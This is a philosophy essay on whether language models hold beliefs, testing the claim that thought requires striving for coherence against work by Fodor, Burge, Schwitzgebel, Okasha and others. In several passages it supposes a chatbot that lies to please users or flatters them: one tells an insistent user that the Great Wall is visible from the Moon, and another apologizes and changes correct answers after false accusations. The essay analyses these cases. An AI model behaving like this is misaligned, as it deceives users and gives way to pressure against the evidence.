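Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that making a belief's content depend on the believer's other beliefs has unacceptable results. Two people with different opinions about zebras may not mean the same thing by "zebra", and then they can't really disagree. The same problem arises for one person over time. When the woman at the pond gives up her belief that the stick is bent, her remaining beliefs have to be about the same stick, with the same concept of bentness. If the revision changed what those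 beliefs meant, she would have changed the subject instead of resolving the conflict. It also seems odd to explain the meanings of "bent" and "straight" by her reaction to the conflict between them, since they conflict because of what each already means.

Holists can reply that only some connections fix content, so changing one's mind about a single stick does not change the concept of bentness. Fodor's standard challenge was to say which connections those are, and no answer has won general agreement. Holists have a stronger reply to the second point. Meaning and sensitivity to conflict might have come into existence together, as the chess bishop and the rule that it moves diagonally did.

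The holists rely on an example that Queloz adapts from Brandom. Suppose a hiker finds a device that lights up when, and only when, it is pointed at a certain kind of thing, and she discovers that it responds to some mushrooms. She can now sort mushrooms into two piles, but if she has no idea whether the light means that a mushroom is poisonous, rare or ripe, she has only labelled them. According to Wilfrid Sellars, words "describe at all, rather than merely label" because they are linked to other words by implication. Brandom concludes that "one must have many concepts in order to have any".

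Fodor could answer that the device lacks thoughts for a different reason. It has a single state that doesn't combine with any other, so it can't represent that a mushroom is *not* of this kind, or that there is another one behind the tree. The example also supports less than the striving view requires. A hiker who learns to infer "poisonous" from the light, and "don't eat it" from "poisonous", uses the light as more than a label, even if she has never faced a conflict. Queloz gets closer to what he needs when he says that understanding "dog" includes knowing that a dog can't be a bird. Someone who called the same animal a dog and a bird, and saw nothing odd in this, would seem not to have understood one of the words. But this covers only a few central exclusions, and a person could respect all of them while ignoring most of the contradictions in his opinions.

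Fodor's atomism is a theory of concepts, and a theory of belief needs more. The thought that there is a zebra in the garden might be a belief, a hope or part of a daydream, and for Fodor the difference lies in what the thought does. A belief must have roughly the effects that ordinary psychology describes, such as leading someone who wants a beer to where he believes the beer is. Ordinary psychology also includes the generalization that people who notice a conflict between two beliefs tend to give one up. Fodor required such generalizations to be largely true of beliefs, but he did not single this one out, so a state could presumably violate it and still be a belief, though not if it violated most of them. Atomism removes the argument that thoughts need coherence to have content, but it leaves open how much coherence a state needs to count as a belief.

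### Perception in simple animals

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) challenges the striving view on the case where it seems most secure, the stick in the pond. Burge starts from the fact that the same pattern of light could reach the eye from a round plate tilted away from the viewer or from an upright oval one, yet the viewer sees one or the other. Automatic processes in the visual system determine which. They also keep the plate looking round when the viewer stands up and the shape on the retina changes, an effect psychologists call perceptual constancy. Constancy also holds for size as an object moves away and for colour as the light changes.

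Burge considers constancies sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are necessary. On his view, perception begins where a good explanation has to mention accuracy and error. An amoeba responds to light, but biologists can explain its response by what happens at its surface, without mentioning either. The animal doesn't carry out the processes that produce constancy, and its visual system doesn't represent the principles those processes follow, just as the planets don't represent Kepler's laws. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) connects this to how widespread perception is, since on Burge's view a creature can perceive without representing the conditions that make perception possible. Schwarz, in a short discussion of the book, mentions the jumping spider, which carefully scans its surroundings.

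If Burge is right, an animal represents a fly when its vision keeps track of the fly's size as the fly moves away, even if the animal could never notice that two of its perceptions disagree. Burge also holds that perceptual systems work largely independently of belief. For example, a straight stick partly in water still looks bent to a woman who knows it is straight. Her visual system does nothing about the conflict with her belief, but it still presents her with a stick that has a particular location and shape.

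Queloz's claim explicitly covers perceptions as well as judgments, so Burge's theory contradicts it. Queloz could limit the claim to judgments on principled grounds, because Burge himself denies that perception has propositional structure. A perception attributes a shape to a thing in view, but it can't be used to think that sticks in general are rigid. A mind that only perceived would have no propositional attitudes, so it would not be a counterexample to any view about what those attitudes require.

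This retreat creates a problem for the striving view, however. Burge suggests that thoughts based on perception may take their reference to particular objects from it. The woman's judgment "that stick is bent" would then be about the stick because her perception is, with no help from her reaction to the conflict. The striving view would be left to explain the rest of the judgment, including what it is to think of something as bent. But the stick example was supposed to explain how two appearances come to be appearances of one object.

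Queloz could also try a bolder answer, because his definition of striving doesn't require any effort by the individual. A visual system that combines ambiguous signals into a stable perception of a single plate might be said to partly fit the definition, since it produces a consistent result from conflicting inputs. Perception would then no longer be a counterexample, but the jumping spider's eyes would be striving for coherence, and striving in this sense is much less than being "bothered by contradictions".

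Some philosophers think that animals without language have full beliefs as well. *Davidson on Believers* examines Davidson's argument that a believer needs the concept of belief. It tests several readings of "concept of belief" against research on children and animals, and finds the argument unsound on each. That removes one reason for denying beliefs to dogs, but it doesn't show that a dog could be indifferent to every conflict among its attitudes. Dogs plainly aren't indifferent. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a key and finds a stranger stops behaving as though its owner had come home.

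### Representation in language models

Burge's theory doesn't require coherence, but it is still hard to satisfy. Language models that work only with text don't satisfy it, since they don't perceive anything. Salmon use smell to find their home stream after crossing an ocean, but Burge denies that they perceive by smell, because their sense of smell doesn't fix both the direction and the distance of anything. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* objects that he generalizes too hastily from vision.

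Goldstein and Levinstein therefore test language models against several other theories of representation. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The theories have five requirements.

- *Information.* The system's internal states must carry information about the world. The researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to read off from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.
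- *Causal power.* The system must use these states, since a probe might find information that plays no part in what the model does. When the researchers altered the internal state that stood for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.
- *Sensible reasoning.* The states must interact roughly as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. A version of the model that had seen only games with three of them did equally well on games that began with the fourth.
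- *Structure.* Relations among the states must mirror relations in the world. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, saw examples of "north" and "east" in grids of numbers and could then identify south and west.
- *Selection.* Some process like evolution must have favoured the states because they track something. A toad has states that respond to small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training, which keeps the weights that reduce errors, is similar enough.

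Philosophers who accept one of these conditions often reject another, and Burge would find two of them unconvincing. In *Perception*, he distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind that information theory describes. He also denies that usefulness for survival determines accuracy. An animal might benefit from a predator detector that goes off too often, perhaps because the false alarms keep it strong and agile, but the alarms would still be false.

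Only the third of the five conditions has much to do with coherence. There, Goldstein and Levinstein say that a model of the world requires representations that are consistent across contexts, and the evidence that language models have them is mixed. One group of researchers found that models could pass the usual tests while their internal representations of a game or a city map varied in coherence. Others think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules. Even the success of the probes is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because a probe that has to label each square black, white or empty cannot show that the model represents a square as both black and white.

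None of the conditions includes a disposition to correct conflicts. If they are sufficient for representation, a system could represent the world without any striving. But Goldstein and Levinstein don't think representation is sufficient for belief, because nearly every theory also ties belief to action. They find some evidence of action in software agents that split a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when a test fails. They also give reasons for doubt. Such an agent gets its goals from the user's instructions and usually starts each session afresh (which is less true of systems with memory), and training may have given it competing tendencies instead of a unified set of goals.

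They consider the instability of models' answers potentially the most serious threat, because it obscures what, if anything, a model's behaviour is pursuing. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation has its own agent, much as Chalmers thinks. Or perhaps the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. On the second reply, the chatbot that tells an insistent user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is lying, and may believe all along that the wall can't be seen from there.

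Both replies appeal to coherence either within a single conversation or in the aim behind the model's statements, rather than across all its statements. Neither is a defense of the idea that something could have beliefs and desires with no stable pattern at all. Goldstein and Levinstein's work thus supports representation without coherence much better than it supports belief without coherence.

### The evidence of ordinary practice

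Few people check a system for consistency before they say that it believes something. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that this ordinary practice is evidence. Users say that chatbots know and want things, and so do scientists, who publish studies of whether models know what they know. Grzankowski and colleagues infer only that people may accept these descriptions until someone finds a good reason not to, not that the descriptions are true. They also hold that anyone whose theory departs from ordinary usage has to justify the departure.

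One supposed reason is close to the argument from incoherence. Critics point out that a model that solves a problem may fail on a slightly different version, and conclude that it never had the relevant ability. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures often have other explanations. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" because their input arrives in chunks of several letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to treat his son says, "That boy is my son." Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, but some gave the same answer when the riddle said the mother had died. People make a similar mistake. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, though they know that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they have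 no beliefs about the Bible.

Grzankowski and colleagues also ask how closely a state must resemble a human belief to count as one. People typically feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe. Some psychologists and philosophers build this discomfort into their theory of belief, while others treat it as a fact about humans that other believers need not share. The tendency to resolve contradictions can be treated in either way too. Defenders of the striving view can't show that belief requires this tendency just by pointing out that people have it. They also need Queloz's argument about content, or something like it.

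However, the case from ordinary practice still relies partly on coherence. Grzankowski and colleagues say that a long exchange can reasonably convince someone that a hidden correspondent has a mind if the correspondent seems to have a coherent view of the world, and they grant that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability. They treat coherence as evidence of a mind, while Davidson treats it as part of what a mind is. Their position therefore allows for an incoherent believer, but it gives no reason to think that a particular incoherent system is one, because the evidence that normally supports the attribution would be missing.

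Ordinary attributions of mental states are also an unreliable guide. People attributed understanding to ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned their own sentences into questions, and many now attribute consciousness to chatbots. Grzankowski and colleagues accept attributions of belief but reject, or at least distrust, attributions of consciousness, because they think belief is less demanding. Davidson would deny that belief is less demanding. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is undemanding on at least one plausible account, Fodor's, which holds that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Human belief may involve more, but they maintain that anything that meets Fodor's conditions has a real, if minimal, kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief".

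### Beliefs that are neither present nor absent

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a person can be in between having a belief and lacking it. In "In-Between Believing" (2001) and "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), he treats believing something as matching, closely enough, the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge would say so if asked, look there if she wanted one, conclude that a trip to the shop can wait, and feel surprised to find the shelf empty. Nobody matches such a profile perfectly. When someone matches part of it and departs from the rest without a good excuse, Schwitzgebel thinks there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she has the belief.

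In a later paper, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark, and she expects less of Black students when she first meets them. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing that all races are equally intelligent, and that once someone has described what she is disposed to say, feel and do, there is no further fact about her belief to discover. Some philosophers would say instead that she has the belief but fails to act on it, and others that her behaviour reveals what she really believes.

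The chatbot in the Great Wall case may have a mixed profile too. It denies that the wall is visible when a user asks without pressing, uses the wall's width correctly in a calculation, and says that the wall is visible when a user insists. On Schwitzgebel's account, there could be nothing more to say about whether it believes that the wall is visible. Its readiness to withdraw the "yes" on seeing its earlier "no" would bring it closer to the profile of someone who believes that the wall is invisible. But this readiness is only one relevant disposition among many, and a system without it could still match the profile well enough in other ways.

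This approach handles the missing threshold better than its rivals because it does not need an exact one. But it is less independent of coherence than it seems. Most of the dispositions in a profile depend on other attitudes, as looking in the fridge depends on wanting a beer. If a system's other apparent beliefs and desires were all as unsettled as the belief in question, an observer would have trouble saying what the system should do if it held that belief, and so whether it matched the profile. Schwitzgebel's account also includes dispositions to have feelings, such as surprise. A chatbot without consciousness would lack all of these, and whether its remaining dispositions could be enough for belief depends on how much the feelings matter.

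### A dispute about cognition or about the word "belief"

Much of this disagreement could remain even if everyone agreed about what a system does. *Davidson on Believers* stresses that Davidson denied animals only beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes, not every cognitive capacity. He could accept Burge's account of a spider's vision and Goldstein and Levinstein's account of Othello-GPT, and still hold that neither the spider nor Othello-GPT believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues could reply that a model has F-beliefs, and Davidson would have little reason to object except to the name. Chalmers introduced the term "quasi-belief" partly to avoid this argument.

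Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything on that basis, without believing it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises the possibility that language models accept claims in this sense instead of believing them. Acceptance varies with the situation and the stakes, whereas belief is supposed to follow the evidence across situations, and the paper questions whether current probes can distinguish the two. A chatbot that adopts an insistent user's claim for one conversation, and reasons sensibly from it, behaves more like the lawyer than like someone who has changed her mind.

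The dispute about content can't be settled by choosing names in this way. Queloz holds that the states of a wholly indifferent system would not be about anything definite, and Fodor and Burge hold that they could be. Othello-GPT gives some support to Fodor and Burge. After researchers alter its internal state for a square, the model predicts moves that would be legal in a position other than the actual one, and the simplest explanation is that it now has the position wrong. That explanation would be just as good if the model had no tendency to detect or repair the error. If it is correct, a state can represent a square as black without any striving for coherence, and Queloz's argument has to be about judgment or belief in particular.

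The word "belief" still matters because people draw conclusions from it. People who hear that a colleague believes the wall is invisible expect him to say so tomorrow, to tell other people the same, and to object if he reads otherwise in a guidebook. They will probably expect the same if they hear that a chatbot believes this, but a chatbot with only an F-belief may do none of these things.

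## What counts as striving for coherence

Queloz defines striving for coherence by two conditions. A system must be robustly disposed to produce coherent outputs (the output condition) and to detect and correct or mitigate departures from coherence (the correction condition). The definition is useful only if these conditions distinguish systems that strive from systems that merely seem to.

### Coherent outputs

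Interpretationists will find it hard to distinguish the output condition from the achievement view. If a chatbot would answer thousands of questions about the Moon in ways that fit together, interpretationists will say its beliefs about the Moon already cohere, even if nobody has asked the questions yet.

The two views might still differ, but only in how much coherence they require. Queloz suggests that a system might need only "a minimal threshold of consistency and coherence" to remain interpretable as a cognitive agent, whereas Davidson asked for a large degree of both.

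It is also hard to say when a disposition toward coherence is "robust". Suppose a chatbot is consistent in short conversations but often contradicts itself in long ones. A defender could say that length interferes with its disposition, as foam keeps a glass from breaking although the glass is still fragile. Some failures must count as interference, or hardly anything would have the disposition, but if all of them do, even a program that answers at random has it. Tugby (2024) finds a similar difficulty in theories of goals. These seem to need claims about what a system would do in other circumstances, and such claims, like analyses of dispositions, are hard to formulate without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. A practical solution for chatbots is to fix the circumstances in advance, for instance as conversations of the length and kind that people ordinarily have with them.

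Whether a system meets the output condition also depends on which outputs count. A model that writes out its reasoning may first suppose that the Great Wall is wide enough to see from the Moon, then calculate that it isn't and drop the idea. If the reasoning trace counts as output, the model contradicts itself every time it changes its mind. Applying the condition to the answers a system settles on makes more sense. For a system that drafts and revises, the condition then means roughly that its corrections usually succeed. The child who makes mostly illegal chess moves but takes each one back would also meet it, because the moves that stand are legal.

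A pocket calculator meets the output condition for arithmetic without striving for anything. It gives 144 for 12 × 12 and 12 for 144 ÷ 12. These answers agree because each is correct, and the calculator doesn't compare them. So only the correction condition makes the striving view different in kind from the achievement view.

### Goals as the correction of error

The idea that a machine can pursue a goal by correcting its errors became influential in the 1940s. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A clock does not qualify, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because its movement has no specific end point. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, and it corrects its course using the difference between where it is heading and where the target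 is, a process engineers call negative feedback. A thermostat also uses negative feedback when it turns on the heating because the room is too cold.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a version of this account in 1977. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel thought a goal-directed system shows both plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means it can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. For example, the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90% whether someone has been drinking or sweating.

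A marble in a bowl seems to have both features, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel did not think the marble had a goal, so he added a requirement to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure.

Queloz's definition belongs to this tradition, with coherence in place of a temperature or a target, and it faces a version of the marble problem. Suppose a chatbot answers a persistent user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, then gives the opposite answer in a new conversation. Nothing carried over from the first conversation, so the chatbot never detected the conflict. It returned to its usual answer as the marble returns to its usual position, even though it seems to have recovered from a disturbance. To exclude such cases, the correction condition should require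 that the system changes its answer because of the conflict and would not have changed it otherwise.

The standard complaint about thermostats is that the theory attributes goals too easily. Thermostats are no problem for the striving view, since they correct temperatures, not conflicts among claims, but some simple devices do correct conflicts. Many airliners measure their airspeed with three sensors, and the flight computer discards a reading that differs from the other two. The computer produces consistent readings, detects departures from consistency and limits the harm they do. It therefore meets both conditions, at least for consistency about airspeed, but few people would say it thinks.

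Okasha judges that attempts to make this approach work have arguably failed, mainly because a system's behaviour often fits several goals. He discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Wright thought that the plankton's goal was to keep the light around them constant, and that this also kept their oxygen supply constant. An observer at a pond could not tell which of the two the plankton were tracking, because light and oxygen vary together, but an experimenter with a lamp could change the light alone. (The benefit to the plankton is more likely to be that they avoid predators, according to Okasha.)

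A chatbot that revises its answers when users complain could be pursuing coherence or the users' approval. The two goals often lead to the same revisions, since people complain about contradictions. A researcher can test for the difference by complaining about a contradiction that isn't there, because a chatbot pursuing approval is more likely to revise its answer anyway.

### Correcting and giving way

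Suppose two chatbots each say that the wall is a few metres wide and that nobody could see it from the Moon, and a user tells each of them, "You've just contradicted yourself." The first compares its two statements, explains that they are consistent and keeps both. The second apologizes and says that the wall is visible after all. The second chatbot has responded to outside feedback, which Queloz's definition allows, but it has become less coherent, because its new answer conflicts with what it said about the width. Agreement with the user isn't one of the dimensions of systematicity, so deferring to the user doesn't in itself count as a correction.

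A researcher could measure the difference by confronting a chatbot with 100 real conflicts among its answers and 100 false accusations of conflict. Let *r* be the share of real conflicts that it repairs, and *f* the share of consistent answers that it changes after a false accusation. Its ability to tell the two apart is then

*r* − *f*.

A chatbot that repairs 90 of the 100 real conflicts and changes 10 of the 100 consistent answers scores .9 − .1 = .8. One that always gives way scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that never changes anything. If the researcher counted only successful repairs, the chatbot that always gives way would score highest.

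Feedback can even move a system away from its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but turns too sharply. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more in the other direction and finally misses the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it lifts a glass of water to the mouth. A chatbot that changed its answer whenever a user asked "Are you sure?" would likewise alternate between no and yes for as long as the user kept asking.

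A chatbot can also remove a real contradiction for a bad reason. When shown its two answers about the wall, it might ask which one the user prefers and keep that one. Its answers would then be consistent, as they would be if it had calculated whether an object of that width could be seen, but only the calculation would rationally support the answer it keeps. Queloz's definition can therefore exclude revision to please the user only if the limited coherence he requires includes some sensitivity to reasons.

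Behaviour that looks like detection may also come from a simple rule. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, and seem to plan them by scanning the ground first. But Okasha reports experiments in which the spiders chose their direction at each moment by whether they saw horizontal lines. A chatbot could similarly follow a rule such as "apologize and change the answer whenever the user writes 'but you said'". The rule would work well if users complained only about real contradictions, but a chatbot following it would also apologize and change its answer when a user falsely accused it of one.

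Okasha thinks the best hope for an objective account of goals is to require an internal state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. For chatbots, this might mean that a model has to represent two claims as conflicting before it revises one. That would exclude the simple rule without a test that happens to expose it. But it would make striving harder to establish, because an observer would have to look inside the model as well as watch what it does.

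### A program that keeps track of reasons

In 1978, Jon Doyle wrote a master's thesis at MIT about a program for removing contradictions. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes Doyle's truth maintenance system as an independent module that maintains beliefs for a problem-solving program. The problem solver gives the module statements and the reasons for them, and the module records which statements the problem solver currently believes.

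Suppose the program is working out when Ann will arrive, and has three beliefs:

1. The trains are running. (The program assumes this unless it has a reason not to.)
2. Ann will arrive by six. (Its reason is belief 1.)
3. Ann will not arrive by six. (Its reason is a message from Ann.)

The problem solver reports that beliefs 2 and 3 contradict each other, and the module traces the reasons for each. The program has accepted the message as given, while belief 2 depends on the assumption that the trains are running. So the module withdraws that assumption, along with belief 2, which has no other support. The module also records why it did this. If the message turns out to be from a different Ann, the module withdraws belief 3 and restores the assumption and belief 2, so the problem solver doesn't have to work them out again.

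The module meets the correction condition. Besides removing contradictions, it drops any belief whose reasons have gone, which people often fail to do. But it doesn't understand trains or arrivals, and it would work in exactly the same way if "Ann will arrive by six" were replaced with "statement 2". It also depends on the problem solver to identify which statements conflict, so it would keep both "Ann is in Bern" and "Ann is in Oslo" unless the problem solver had marked them as incompatible.

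One could object that the module is only part of a program, and that a conflict-checking part of a person's brain would not think on its own either. The module and the problem solver together are a better candidate for a thinker. But if the problem solver only looks up timetables, adding it makes little difference.

### The Apperception Engine

Richard Evans and his colleagues built a program that constructs a coherent theory from the start instead of repairing contradictions one by one. They based it on Kant and named it the Apperception Engine, after a philosophical term for taking in information as part of a unified whole. The main example in *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) has two sensors, each of which is on or off at any moment, and some of the readings are missing.

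| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A, reading | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor B, reading | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| Sensor A, theory | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| Sensor B, theory | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |

Under the theory in the last two rows, each sensor cycles through three hidden states. It is on in the first two and off in the third. Sensor B starts in the first state and sensor A in the second. The theory reproduces every reading and fills in the gaps.

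For Evans and colleagues, a theory that fits the readings does not yet make sense of them. It must also meet four conditions of unity:

- *Spatial unity.* A chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- *Conceptual unity.* Constraints tie the theory's concepts together. For example, a sensor is always either on or off, and never both.
- *Static unity.* Everything that is true at the same moment satisfies all of the theory's constraints.
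- *Temporal unity.* General rules determine how each moment leads to the next.

Static unity is close to what philosophers call consistency, and the other conditions require more. In the example, the theory has to include a relation between the two sensors, even though the relation doesn't help predict the readings. But the conditions are useful overall, since the engine performed noticeably worse when the researchers turned off any one of them. With all four, it reached human level on a set of intelligence tests about continuing sequences.

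In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) discusses a choice much like the one between achieving coherence and striving for it. Kant says that when we experience an event, we presuppose that it follows something else according to a rule. Among Kant scholars, Michael Friedman thinks this means we must already have found the rule, while Béatrice Longuenesse thinks it means only that we are "so constituted as to search for it". Evans gives a practical reason for building the engine on the stronger interpretation: an agent that merely believed there was some rule could not predict the next sensor reading or fill in a missing one.

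This is a good reason to want a machine to find rules, but a weak reason to think cognition requires finding them. Evans describes the weaker agent as content to know that a rule exists somewhere, but an agent built to search for rules would keep looking and would often find them. Until it found one, it could still have beliefs about the sensors, just as people have beliefs about the weather that they can't turn into a forecast.

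The engine easily meets the output condition, because any theory it accepts is unified. It is less clear whether it meets the correction condition. It takes in the whole sequence at once, and Evans says it would have to build a new theory from scratch each time another reading arrived. If an eleventh reading contradicted its theory, it would not look for the mistake. The definition doesn't specify how much of a system's earlier view has to survive a correction. But unlike the engine, the woman who finds that her stick is straight keeps her belief that it is rigid and uses that belief to work out what went wrong.

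Some philosophers would dispute that the engine lacks cognition. Evans interprets Kant as holding that experience simply is a unified set of intuitions, which are representations of particular things and their attributes. He adds that processes below the level of the person unify them, without deliberate effort by the agent. If he is right, and the engine's representations are intuitions, it is hard to deny that the engine has experience. In a review, Compston (2024) takes Evans to claim that an AI built on Kant's principles could be a person in at least some essential respects. Baiasu (2022) argues in *The Challenge of (Self-)Consciousness* that it is unwarranted to claim that some programs are themselves cognitive agents. The case for calling the present engine a thinker is weak in any event, because each of the worlds it has made sense of contains less than 300 bits of data, about 40 typed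 characters.

### If striving is not enough

If the flight computer and Doyle's program strive for coherence but don't think, then striving is not sufficient for thought. This doesn't refute Queloz, who claims only that striving is necessary. A counterexample to his claim would have to think without striving for coherence.

If a chatbot detects and repairs its contradictions, that alone is little evidence that it thinks, because a flight computer does the same. A clear failure to do so would be stronger evidence that it doesn't think, provided that Queloz is right that thinking requires striving for coherence.

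The examples also challenge his argument about content. By the standard he applies to robots that combine vision with language, the flight computer treats its three readings as readings of one airspeed, because it treats a mismatch among them as something to correct. Perhaps it does in a minimal sense, but then a system can treat its states as being about the same thing without having any beliefs. The striving view would need a further condition to explain what makes a state a belief, such as how the state combines with others or guides action.

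A defender could reply that such devices don't strive, because they handle only the conflicts their designers anticipated. This reply would help the case for chatbots, since a user can point out a contradiction to them on almost any subject. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone can have beliefs about bridges without caring whether their views on the afterlife are consistent. If striving in a single domain is enough for an engineer to have beliefs about that domain, the defender has to explain why it isn't enough for a flight computer. The defender might answer that even an engineer's beliefs about one bridge can conflict in countless ways that nobody listed in advance, while three airspeed readings can conflict in only a few.

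Dennett's view offers another solution. He saw no sharp line between really having beliefs and behaving as if one had them, so he could place the flight computer at the bottom of a long scale. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, and points out that a scale can have clear cases at both ends even if nobody can say where the line falls.

### Four systems compared

The table applies both conditions to four simplified systems. The last column shows how each system responds to a user who wrongly accuses it of contradicting itself.

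| System | Coherent outputs? | Detects and corrects conflicts? | Response to a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that answers at random | No | No | Changes its answer half the time |
| Database that rejects contradictions | Consistent, within its rules | Yes, within its rules | Changes nothing |
| Chatbot that revises for reasons | Mostly | Yes | Explains why its answers agree |
| Chatbot that revises to agree | Only if the user is consistent | No, it responds to complaints | Apologizes and changes its answer |

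If someone asks the random program the same yes/no question ten times, the chance that all ten answers agree is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512.

Pointing out the conflict doesn't help, because the program's next answer is also random. The definition therefore excludes at least one kind of system, even if it includes some very simple ones.

The database is harder to classify. Suppose its rules allow only one width for each wall, and someone has mistakenly entered 500 metres for the Great Wall. When another user tries to enter the correct width, the database rejects it. The records stay consistent, but only because the database keeps whichever entry came first, regardless of the evidence. It therefore meets both conditions for consistency but neither for rational support. Doyle's program does better because it uses recorded reasons to decide what to give up.

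The agreeable chatbot repeats its user's opinions, so it can seem more coherent than it is. A user with consistent opinions about the Moon will get consistent answers for hours and may conclude that the chatbot has a settled view. A user with contradictory opinions would get contradictory answers, so the chatbot's disposition to produce coherent outputs is not robust. It also corrects itself only when someone complains, whether or not there is anything to correct. Of the four, only the chatbot that revises for reasons clearly meets both conditions across many subjects, though a good score on this test would still not show that it has beliefs.

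### Who does the interpreting

Queloz says that a language model must be "interpretable as" striving, and shortly afterwards that cognition must strive. The first statement could make striving depend on an observer, while the second makes it a fact about the system. There is a similar ambiguity in Rosenblueth and colleagues, who defined purpose by how someone may interpret behaviour, and admitted that this was vague, but also called some machines "intrinsically purposeful".

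Queloz adds that if a model needs to remain interpretable as a cognitive system, the need "comes from us". Whether the model strives for coherence doesn't depend on that need. Users differ in how much they need a chatbot to have a coherent perspective, but its disposition to correct its contradictions is the same for all of them, just as a rope can hold the same weight whether someone needs it for climbing or for tying up a parcel.

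It still matters who the interpreter is. Ordinary users are poorly placed to judge, because each sees only their own conversations. They may also be too generous. Okasha cites evidence that people from an early age see intentions and purposes where there are none. If users' impressions settled whether a chatbot was striving for coherence, it could qualify by hiding its contradictions well. A better interpreter would compare many conversations and accuse the system of contradicting itself, sometimes correctly and sometimes falsely. The interpreter's findings would depend on what the system does and would do, so on this reading the striving is in the system.

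Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. A firefly's mating display and a tadpole's growth into a frog may have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone pursuing an aim. If that is true of all goals, "striving" may be a projection too. But a chatbot that repairs 90 out of 100 real conflicts and resists 90 out of 100 false accusations of conflict would still differ from one that always concedes. Queloz could describe that difference without the word "striving" and keep his requirement.

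Interpretation plays a larger part in deciding what counts as a conflict. Suppose a chatbot says that the wall is visible from the Moon and later that it isn't, then explains that its first answer assumed a powerful telescope. Whether it contradicted itself depends on what it meant. An observer has to know what the sentences mean to find the conflicts, but on Queloz's view the sentences express attitudes only if the chatbot is interpretable as striving to remove conflicts. This seems circular, but it causes little trouble for a chatbot that writes English. Its sentences mean something in English whether or not it believes them, so an observer can usually see that two of them conflict and watch what it does next. A system that kept its records in its own notation would be much harder to test. Like Davidson's interpreter listening to Kurt, the observer would have to assume that most of the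 records fit together to work out what any of them meant.

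## Whether striving requires desires

An accountant who finds that two totals disagree goes back through the receipts until she finds the mistake. Someone who says that she couldn't do this without desires might mean any of three things:

- Her checking is itself a desire. To strive for matching totals is to want them to match.
- Her checking presupposes a desire. She checks because she wants something, perhaps her salary, and would stop if she didn't.
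- Her checking occurs only alongside desires. Anything that can check accounts as she does also wants things, but those wants need not explain the checking.

Queloz writes that striving for coherence "need not presuppose" desires. If he is right, striving is not itself a desire and does not depend on one, but it may still be true that everything that strives and has beliefs also has desires.

### Striving without wanting

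Defenders of the striving view have a good reason not to treat striving as a desire. Desires are propositional attitudes, and Queloz holds that nothing has such attitudes unless it strives for coherence. If striving also required a desire, neither could exist before the other. They might still arise together, but then the desire would not explain the striving.

A desire for coherence would also achieve nothing on its own. A man believes that the bakery closes at five, believes that it closes at six, and wants his beliefs to agree. That desire can affect his beliefs only if he combines it with the two beliefs and concludes that he must give one up. If he had no tendency to fit his attitudes together, he could have all three and change none of them, and a further desire to act on his desire for coherence would not help. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895, with a tortoise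 that accepts the premises of an argument, and every premise Achilles adds about what follows from what, but never draws the conclusion. So the most basic striving for coherence can't be a desire for coherence, though it might depend on some other desire, or on something simpler than a desire.

J. David Velleman describes how a basic disposition of this kind could work in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000). People can believe, suppose or imagine that there is milk in the fridge, and each involves treating it as true in some way. Velleman thinks that belief differs from the other two because believers or their cognitive systems regulate it for truth. Believers can do this deliberately, by weighing evidence, but their cognitive systems can also do it without their intending anything. A man who opens the fridge and sees an empty shelf stops believing that there is milk before he has formed any aim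 about the matter. Velleman is writing about truth rather than coherence, but conflicting beliefs can't all be true, so a system that regulates beliefs for truth will tend to remove the conflicts it detects.

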